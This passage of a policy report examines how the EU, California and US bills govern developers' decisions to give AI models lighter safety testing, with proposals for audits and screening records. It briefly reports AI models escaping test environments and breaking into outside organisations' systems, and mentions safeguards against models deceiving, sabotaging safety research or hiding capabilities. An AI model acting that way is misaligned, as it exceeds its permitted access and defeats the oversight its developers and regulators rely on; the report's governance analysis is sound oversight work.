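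These requirements would fill several gaps in the companies' own disclosures. A developer has to describe how scores compare across versions of the model, which OpenAI's system card for o1 did not do on release day. The random samples let the AI Office check some of the grading for itself. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework already includes the Code's requirement to name the conditions under which a justification would fail.

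The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. It doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the justification for accepting the risks, but it can leave out the comparison with the reference model and the reason for having no outside evaluators. The AI Office might therefore not see the case for lighter assessment until three weeks after the model goes on the market.

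The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. If a model is similarly safe or safer, they don't have to publish a summary at all. This exemption is bad for the public because nobody outside the company and the AI Office can then check whether the model qualified for it. A one-page summary that names the reference model and lists both models' scores would take little work.

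### Twenty business days

Like the company frameworks, the Code sets no minimum testing time, but it gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. That time covers designing or adapting the tests, debugging and running them, and analysing the results. Outside evaluators must also get adequate time, judged by the same standard.

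By that standard, the testing periods of a few days reported in 2025 were far too short. SecureBio's was closer to the standard, with 15 weekdays between first receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and submitting its final report. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the Code, because the right period depends partly on how new the method is, and a team that reuses its tests needs less time.

The Code requires "adequate staffing" for evaluation teams but sets no headcount. Teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A relevant PhD or three years of directly relevant work would indicate that someone is qualified. Teams also need enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

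The Code requires testers to elicit at least as much capability from the model as a realistic attacker could, and the chapter lists fine-tuning among the suitable techniques. After the Code came out, OpenAI would have had more difficulty arguing that no standard required fine-tuning, at least for a danger where a realistic attacker could retrain the model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. A regulation that took effect eight days later specifies how it evaluates models, including how developers must provide access and how it appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation also covers proceedings that can lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The AI Office could therefore have experts test a model instead of relying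 only on the developer's argument that it is similarly safe.

The Act also lets a panel of independent scientific experts send the Commission an alert about a model if a simple majority agrees, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The Commission can then request documents, evaluate the model or ask the developer to take action.

So far, enforcement has mostly consisted of requests for information. In August, the Commission used its new powers for the first time, asking leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission did not name the companies. By October, the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations' systems that summer. *‘AI must remain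 under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

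No known action concerns a decision to skip or shorten an assessment. The planned investigations are about models that escaped from test environments. But the Commission's requests to developers also covered external evaluation, so a developer that used no outside evaluators because it considered a model similarly safe might have to defend that decision in its answer.

The investigations could still affect how early the AI Office can intervene. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the testing during which the models escaped. Others, quoted anonymously by Bloomberg, think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption does cover such testing, the AI Office may have little power over a poor screening decision until the developer releases the model.

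### Objections to the Code

Industry critics of an earlier draft argued that it reversed the burden of proof by making developers demonstrate their compliance. They also said many of its commitments on systemic risk were too prescriptive, and feared that the Code would lock in safety practices that were changing quickly.

The first objection describes the Model Report fairly, but the developer should bear the burden of proof for a not-near declaration, because it has the model and the test results and knows how the model was trained. A regulator that had to prove a model dangerous before seeing any of this would rarely succeed. The second objection is weak against the final screening rules, because developers choose their own trigger points and benchmarks and decide which gains are minor. The paperwork still takes real effort, especially for small companies, although they are allowed to give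 less detail in their reports.

AI Frontiers' guest commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) called the chapter a powerful incentive for developers to adopt measurably safer practices. The drafters, who include safety researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, had concerns, mainly about how the Commission would apply the rules. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computation threshold within a few years, and recommended updating the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

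A more direct safety objection is that the reference-model conditions rely heavily on light-weight benchmarks, which can miss a new ability. The condition about other differences between the models is meant to catch what the benchmarks miss. But it covers only differences that the developer knows about or has reasonable grounds to suspect, and a developer that runs fewer tests will know about fewer differences.

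The AI Office can make up for this only if it has enough people to question the reports it receives. The drafters wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Pisonero Hernández, a journalist at Agence Europe, reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff were working on AI safety shortly before the enforcement powers took effect.

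## California's disclosure law and the US bills that would go further

California relies mainly on developers to publish their reasons for giving a model a lighter assessment, whereas in Europe developers submit them to a regulator. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, while SB 53 mostly requires them to describe their practices and follow them.

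### What a developer must publish

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A model trained with less falls outside the law, however capable it is. Most of the duties that affect testing apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of them must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it, explaining how it defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it assesses whether a model has reached them;
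- explain in the framework how it decides that a changed model is different enough to need a new report;
- publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), one of the law's aims is to make developers more transparent about how they define and assess safety thresholds. The law doesn't set the thresholds, choose the tests or require a minimum testing period.

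The developer therefore still decides whether a model needs a full assessment, but a wrong decision can now break the law in two ways. If the developer has promised in its framework to do a full assessment in certain circumstances, skipping it in those circumstances is a violation. And a statement in the release report that the model is not near a threshold is a public statement about catastrophic risk, so it must not be materially false.

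Under SB 53, California can punish a dishonest declaration much more easily than an honest one that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a developer announces that automated tests put its new model well below its threshold for biological weapons. The state can act if the developer never ran the tests, because the statement is then false. But if it ran the tests and they missed the danger, it has probably broken no law, because SB 53 protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

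A developer can also disclose very little. Its report has to summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework, so an assessment that the framework lets it skip doesn't have to appear. If the developer decides that an update isn't a substantial modification, it doesn't have to publish a report. It may also redact trade secrets and security details, though it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

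### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, this was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, though the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

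*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without appearing to have put in place safeguards that its Preparedness Framework called for. The safeguards applied to models with High cyber capability and were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. If the claim is right, OpenAI failed to follow its framework, which SB 53 had made binding.

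OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. There, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

OpenAI needed to be right about both the rule's meaning and the model's ability. Its claim about the model's ability was a not-near declaration, and the evidence for it was thin. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests, supported by the judgment of its own experts and its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for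 completing tasks independently. The predecessor's results don't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had enough autonomy to need the safeguards, because nobody had specified how much was enough.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents' wording of the rule didn't look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI was blaming the wording to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The timing supports him, because a clarification published on the same day as the model can't guide the decision to release it. It also leaves outsiders wondering whether the company would have read its rule the same way a month earlier. The Midas Project similarly said that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

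The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including the new ones on AI, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

### Is a vague framework safer than a precise one?

OpenAI could defend itself by pointing to ambiguity only because its framework was unclear. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for safety frameworks. The advantage of vague wording becomes clearer if one imagines the companies' retesting rules as binding commitments under the law and asks what the state would have to prove after a developer skipped a full assessment:

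| Rule | What the state would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026: reassess after six months of accumulated improvements | That six months had passed |
| Anthropic, until February 2026: reassess after a fourfold gain in effective compute | The size of a gain that Anthropic measures itself |
| OpenAI: assess a model with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold | That the chance was plausible, although OpenAI gives no number |
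| Google: reassess if it believes a gain could undermine its earlier justification | That Google believed this and went ahead anyway |

The first rule would be by far the easiest for the state to enforce. When Anthropic finished its evaluations three days late in 2024, it reported the lapse voluntarily, and nobody could fine it. Under SB 53, the same admission could be evidence of a violation. Google's rule would be the hardest to enforce, because the state would need something like an internal email to show what staff really believed.

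A vague rule is safer for a company that expects to skip assessments, but a precise rule that is easy to satisfy is even safer. A developer that promises only to run one automated test before each release can prove that it kept its promise. It can't prove that when the promise is vague, and vague wording didn't spare OpenAI a public accusation.

SB 53 also makes a demanding rule less risky than it first appears, because a developer can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and justifies it. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that this made the alleged violation "especially embarrassing". He said a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, change it as needed, and neither violate it nor lie about it. If OpenAI thought its safeguards should depend on autonomy, it could have changed the framework before the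 release and explained why.

The case also shows that the law can discourage caution. OpenAI's duty to add safeguards arose because it had treated the model as High without being sure. If it had instead declared the model below High because it lacked definitive evidence, the Midas Project would have had no safeguard rule to cite. A company's lawyers might reasonably conclude that saying "we cannot rule it out" now carries more legal risk than saying "it does not reach the threshold". The good-faith protection doesn't fully solve this, because it covers what a developer states, not whether the developer followed its framework.

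A complaint like the one in February would be harder to prove under OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, because the framework leaves threshold decisions to "holistic judgment".

### Who checks

The Midas Project found its case by comparing a published framework with a published system card. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had predicted this kind of enforcement in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It complained that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

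This kind of enforcement works worst for models that only a company's own staff use. In July 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to have met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which calls for safeguards even during development. But SB 53 requires a public report only when a model is released. For models used internally, a large developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Outsiders could ask whether the OpenAI model had met the threshold because it had attacked another company.

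On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how California should implement the law. It gives a more favourable account of the law's design. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they have much of the expertise, and lets government bodies verify their claims. This generates evidence for later laws without setting fixed rules that may soon be out of date.

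However, the study treats verification as unfinished. It finds that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also lists early choices for the state, including which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

The level of detail matters most when a developer declares that a model is not near a safety threshold. A state official can't verify that a developer followed its screening rule if the rule doesn't specify when a model needs a full assessment. But California has limited power to demand more detail. The legislature removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General make rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and instead directed the Department of Technology to recommend changes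 in the law to legislators.

The state would also need people who can judge the answers. Of the study's 13 writers, one has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services. A member of the study's advisory group has moved to OpenAI. This suggests that companies and regulators are hiring from the same small group of people, though it doesn't discredit the study.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, could have gone further on this point. The version the legislature first passed barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could then have challenged an incorrect declaration that a model was not near a safety threshold, even if the developer had made it honestly and followed its own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to a version that dropped this ban and came much closer to California's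 law. That version creates a dedicated oversight office within the state's financial regulator, which may help with verification, but the developer still decides which models to assess in full.

### Three federal bills

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California could keep SB 53. They differ on whether anyone besides the developer would decide how thoroughly to assess a model:

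| Bill | Status | Who evaluates | Could a developer release a model on its own not-near declaration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Put forward by Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | Probably, unless the government blocks the model |
| MONITOR Act | Announced on 3 December by Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | No, it would need approval |
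| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | No, the evaluators would test the model first |

The FRONTIER Act would change the developer's decision least, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Under its July version, as summarised in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would each have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The organisation would continuously assess the developer's framework and safeguards and could see unredacted records at any time.

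Such an organisation could examine and criticise a decision to skip testing, which nobody can do systematically under SB 53. But the summary includes no power to order a full assessment. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could restrict the model. A poorly supported declaration that a model is not near a threshold would rarely meet that standard, so the developer could often ignore the criticism until the next audit.

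Under the July version, a new official in the Commerce Department, rather than each developer, would decide what counts as substantially modifying a model. The official would have 180 days to write the criteria. Under SB 53, each developer explains its own method for deciding this. Precise common criteria would make it harder for developers to avoid a new report by calling a much-improved model an update.

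The July version also had stronger penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could cost a developer $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if the state counted it as a single violation. In exchange, the bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers in the areas it covered, and its drafters named California's and New York's laws as targets. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors. Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

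Schiff's MONITOR Act would make a developer obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A developer could still argue that a model is too weak to need every test, but it would have to convince someone who could block the release.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before internal or external deployment, and the models would have to meet standards set by the government. The draft thus covers the period before release, when the public learns almost nothing under SB 53. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

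Screening would continue under either licensing or government testing, because evaluators with dozens of models to examine would still have to give some of them less attention and would need a rule for choosing which. Unlike developers, these evaluators would not lose sales by choosing a longer test.

None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must start again in the next, which Democrats will control. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures wouldn't take effect for another 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. At its pace from June to October 2026, Anthropic would release about 32 more Claude models in those 18 months.

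### Would outsiders decide better?

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act argue mainly that companies have a conflict of interest. "No industry gets to police itself," Rep. Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said more mildly that companies should be able to show they have done the necessary work before their systems go into wide use. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for government standards and mandatory, independent audits. They pointed out that under voluntary disclosure, companies decide how much to reveal.

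The most serious objection is that nobody knows how to do the required testing well enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this about a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed, because its risk evaluations and third-party audits depended on methods that do not yet exist. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* uses the same problem to argue for private verifiers over government testers. It argues that researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model but can't say when they have tested enough to call it safe. Licensing private verifiers, in its view, would draw money and talent into the field, which now depends on a few small organisations such as METR and Apollo Research that have to negotiate for access.

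Congress has good reason not to write particular tests into law while testing methods are immature. But developers have to use the same methods, so that immaturity is a poor reason to leave the decision with them. If nobody can say when testing is sufficient, a developer's claim that it needs to do less testing deserves more scrutiny.

Outside evaluators may have conflicts of interest too. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire their own verifiers, and a verifier that objected too often might lose its client. To address this risk, the bill calls for an annual federal report on the verifiers' independence. Government evaluators don't depend on developers for income, but they may face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, had recently been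 asked to report informally to a White House office. That arrangement could let an administration press for a lighter assessment of a model it wanted released quickly, or a heavier one for a company it disliked.

Frontier developers may have to accept some outside scrutiny before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given them until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

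## Proposals to make the decision to skip testing open to review

An outside auditor reviewing a decision to skip testing can check whether the developer followed its own rule and whether its conclusion was right. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) calls the first check a compliance review and the second an adequacy review. The two reviews can reach different results. OpenAI was probably right that GPT-4.1 was not dangerous, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had followed its procedure. Anthropic seems to have followed its procedure in August 2026, but METR thought the company's models might already have crossed the threshold.

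A review before release can stop a mistake from reaching the public, but it may have to be finished within days. If the review happens after release, it can take months, while customers are already using the model. That delay is worst for a model that people can download, because the developer can't take it back.

### What twelve frameworks promise

A compliance review needs rules that someone can check, and most frameworks have few of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, since revised) scores the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion and marked down phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored each part, and two others then checked the scores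 for consistency.

The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how a developer defines unacceptable risk and measures how close a model is to it. The median was 20% for governance, which covers who decides and who can challenge them. A developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance, so other companies have already made many of the commitments that a given developer lacks.

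Stelling and colleagues also found that two developers had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the August 2025 version of its policy said only that it "may" give them fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils in its framework and later replaced them with an unnamed "appropriate governance function". It had also given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a substantial acceleration of AI research, then removed the example. These changes may be sensible responses to what the developers learned, but readers can't tell unless the reasons are recorded. The researchers cite version 3 of Anthropic's policy as a counterexample, because Anthropic dropped a major commitment but explained its reasons at length.

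The scores measure written commitments, so a company with careful staff but a vague framework scores poorly. A developer can also earn credit for setting a threshold that is far too high. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write G42's framework, which came third. The study discloses this and publishes the reasons for every score.

### Triggers and margins fixed in advance

Developers can limit their discretion most directly by writing down, before training a model, what result will require a full assessment. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments. For example, Anthropic wrote in its policy that it "may" ask outside experts for input, but it could have listed the conditions under which it would ask.

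Few developers do this for the timing of tests. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers on how often they commit to evaluating their models, and seven received 10% or less. Naver, a South Korean internet company, received 90% for testing every three months or after a sixfold gain in performance. Anthropic received the only perfect score, for the fourfold and six-month triggers in version 2.2 of its policy. It abandoned that rule in February 2026.

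A trigger is easy to write, but a cautious one can be expensive to follow because it sends many harmless models for expert testing. A trigger can also be precise but rely on the wrong measure. The Future of Life Institute compared the 2025 frameworks and found that xAI had set a clear numerical limit for biological and chemical risk: its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. This measures refusals, so a model that knew how to make a weapon could still pass by refusing to answer.

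Developers' strongest objection is that tests go out of date faster than they can rewrite their rules. That is a good reason to put an expiry date on each trigger and to allow changes. But when a developer changes a limit, it could still publish the old limit, the new one and the reason, and apply the change only to models it hasn't started testing. That would let it update its limits but prevent it from moving one after seeing a model's score.

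### A written case that the model can't do it

A developer could instead justify each decision in writing. Engineers in other industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In one type, called an inability case, the developer argues that the risk would be acceptable even if every safeguard failed, because the model lacks the dangerous ability.

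The Frontier Model Forum suggests showing that an attacker would still face a bottleneck, such as a lack of laboratory skill, even if everyone had the model. A developer can also argue by comparison with an earlier model, but if that model was safe only because of specific safeguards, the new one needs the same safeguards. A written case should therefore state whether it relies on such safeguards.

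Writing the argument down also shows where it could fail. Suppose an attacker has to overcome three bottlenecks, and for each one there is a 10% chance that testers wrongly concluded the model couldn't help. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three conclusions are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if the same poor elicitation would cause all three errors, the chance could be close to 10%. A reviewer would want to know which case is closer to the truth, and couldn't tell from a table of scores.

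An inability case takes more work than a trigger, because specialists have to build the argument and other specialists have to read it. A company can also easily write one for a conclusion it has already reached. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic preferred the flexibility of making a case over a fixed set of evaluations approved by its board. That flexibility is useful when a benchmark turns out to be flawed, but it also lets a developer drop a test that produced an inconvenient result. Listing the planned tests before running them would make a dropped test harder to hide.

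### Reporting standards

An outsider can't judge even a well-argued case if the developer leaves out how it ran the tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which they wrote after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Several items bear directly on a decision to skip further testing. A developer should report:

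- which version it tested and, if that wasn't the released one, an estimate of the difference in capability;
- which results would rule the dangerous ability in or out;
- what evidence would prove its overall conclusion wrong, and whether it decided this in advance;
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release;
- any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met fully or partly by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No developer gave a concrete condition that would prove its conclusion wrong.

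The o3 report shows how much an omitted detail can matter. On a virology test from SecureBio, OpenAI found that o3 scored 59%, the same as o1. Anyone using o1 as the reference model would have concluded that nothing had changed. But OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. When SecureBio later used a harder format, in which a model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a nine-point gain that the easier format had hidden. SecureBio published the harder format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have used it.

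Comparing a model only with others in its family can mislead in another way, by leaving out how it compares with human experts. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests alongside those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of these.

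Reporting takes little extra work for a developer that has already run the tests, and McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template. The main weakness is that a developer can meet the standard in full with a bad test, because, as they acknowledge, it covers the quality of the reporting and not of the tests. It also doesn't address tests that the developer never ran, unless the developer has to report skipping them.

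### Reviews of compliance

For a compliance review by an outside firm, Homewood and colleagues recommend turning each of the developer's promises into specific controls and testing a random set of them. For a screening rule, the controls might require staff to set the score limits before testing begins, record the reference model, and have a named person approve the result. The reviewer could then check ten releases for records of these steps.

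No single type of firm is well suited to the work. The four largest accounting firms know how to run such reviews but know little about frontier AI, while METR and Apollo Research have the opposite problem. The researchers therefore suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation firm. For companies willing to go beyond the minimum, they recommend holding a review every 12 months and delaying some releases until the company complies in key areas.

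An annual review would come late for most screening decisions. If Anthropic kept releasing models at its pace from June to October 2026, it would release about 22 between one review and the next. The review would still be useful, because staff tend to be more careful when they expect someone to check. But the company would have to pay fees and spend management time on it, which may be too much for a small developer.

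A developer can comply fully with a rule that requires almost nothing. Homewood et al. warn that vague commitments could reduce a review to ticking boxes, and propose that reviewers list every commitment too unclear to assess. A published finding that reviewers could not tell whether Google had followed its reassessment rule would put more pressure on the company than another complaint about the rule's wording.

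The developer may also limit the review to procedure. Stelling and colleagues note that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy committed the company to roughly annual outside reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could check that Anthropic had compared a model's gain with its fourfold trigger, but not whether it had measured the gain sensibly.

### Audits with access to internal evidence

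To check the conclusion itself, an outsider needs the model and the unpublished evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of audit, with rough and very uncertain costs:

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What it could reveal about skipped testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests can find |
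| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Selective use of results, or staff departing from the stated rule |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 2, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's tests, read its decision records, interview staff, and check that the model they examined was the one customers were using. METR's autumn 2026 work at Anthropic had some of these features, though it covered one threshold and METR had less than full access.

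The paper also describes "portfolio blindness," in which an auditor examines a company's best-known model, finds it well controlled, and misses a riskier one. This mistake is easy to make when a developer screens out its smaller models, because the flagship then has much more evidence on file. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of every model that skipped a full assessment.

A level 1 audit of all 22 models that Anthropic might release in a year would cost about $7 million to $13 million. A company of that size could afford this, but finding enough auditors would be harder, since METR's work on a single threshold took eleven weeks.

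Audits also go out of date quickly, since a new tool or a looser filter can change the risk within days. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. If an auditor approved a model on the assumption that it could not run code, the approval would end on the day the developer let it run code.

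### Random full assessments

An auditor can review a developer's reasons for skipping a test without learning what the test would have found. Fully assessing a random sample of the models exempted from full assessment would provide those results for the sampled models. Nobody seems to have published a detailed scheme for this. The closest ideas are Brundage's proposals to repeat a sample of internal tests and to inspect random logs, and Homewood's proposal to check controls at random.

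A workable scheme might have an outside body pick at random one in ten of the models a developer decided not to test, after the developer has committed to its reasons in writing. The developer couldn't predict which decisions the body would check. If the developer wrongly skipped testing for five models, the chance that the body would pick at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the body picked one model in five instead, the chance would rise to 67%.

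Random draws are much worse at proving that a screen is safe. In the invented example at the start of this report, about 1.2% of the models that passed the screen were above the threshold. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate was no higher than this, assessors would need to test about 260 randomly drawn models and find none above the threshold. A company that released 22 models a year, all of which passed the screen, would need more than a century to reach that number.

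Developers could learn more from each draw by predicting the result beforehand. Suppose staff expect three screened-out models to score 40, 35 and 50 in a full assessment, against a threshold of 85, and the models actually score 52, 49 and 63. All three are below the threshold, but the predictions were too low by an average of 13 points. The developer should therefore send any model with a predicted score above about 70 for full testing.

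Critics could fairly say that this uses scarce experts on the models least likely to be dangerous. An outside body could reduce the waste by more often selecting models that came close to a limit. It could also allow assessments after release, except for models that people can download. If it selected one model in ten, a company like Anthropic would face about two extra assessments a year.

### An example of a screening record

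Most of these proposals need the same thing from the developer, a record of the decision written when it was made. One page would be enough. Here is a record for an invented model called Heron Mini, with the judgment call that each entry exposes:

| Entry | What the developer writes | Judgment call exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | New public model, so the framework applies | Whether the framework covers the model |
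| Reference model | Heron, which passed a full assessment on 12 March | Whether the model differs enough to need its own |
| Changes | Smaller than Heron; extra training on code; can work unattended for four hours, up from one | Whether the model differs enough to need its own |
| Version tested | Checkpoint of 2 June without refusals; the release version of 11 June has more training in tool use | Which version testers receive |
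| Testing | 26 staff hours on 3–5 June, including 6 on elicitation | How long testers have |
| Scores | Biology 41 (limit 55); hacking 57 (limit 60); each ±4. Staff set the limits on 20 May | What counts as ruling the threshold out |
| Dissent | One tester wants another week because the hacking score rose 5 points in the last round | How long testers have; what counts as ruling the threshold out |
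| Decision | Head of safety approved release without a full assessment on 12 June | Who made all five calls |
| Reopen if | The release version gains more than 3 points on either test; customers can fine-tune it; an outsider gets a score above a limit | Which version testers receive; what counts as ruling the threshold out |

A reviewer who checked only the procedure would probably approve this decision, because staff set the limits before they ran the tests, both scores are below those limits, and a named person signed.

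The biology result looks sound, because even the top of its range is 10 points below the limit. The hacking result does not look sound, because its range of 53 to 61 includes the limit and the score was still rising when testing stopped. The developer then trained the model further in using tools, which could easily raise the score again. The longer working time might also help with an attack in ways a short test would miss. A reviewer could ask the developer to repeat the hacking tests on the 11 June version and give the dissenting tester the extra week, without demanding new work on biology.

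Without the record, the public might have read only that Heron Mini "does not reach the threshold". Anyone can also use the last entry after release. If customers became able to fine-tune the model in September, for example, anyone could ask whether the developer had reopened its decision.

### Secrecy, dependence and paperwork

Developers worry that publishing such records would help attackers or competitors. Some details are dangerous to publish, including test questions about weapons and the methods testers use to get past refusals. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer omit these, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about what it saw. The record for Heron Mini contains no such details, though an attacker might use the model's hacking score to decide which model to try. The developer could publish only that the score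 is "within 5 points of the limit" and give reviewers the exact score.

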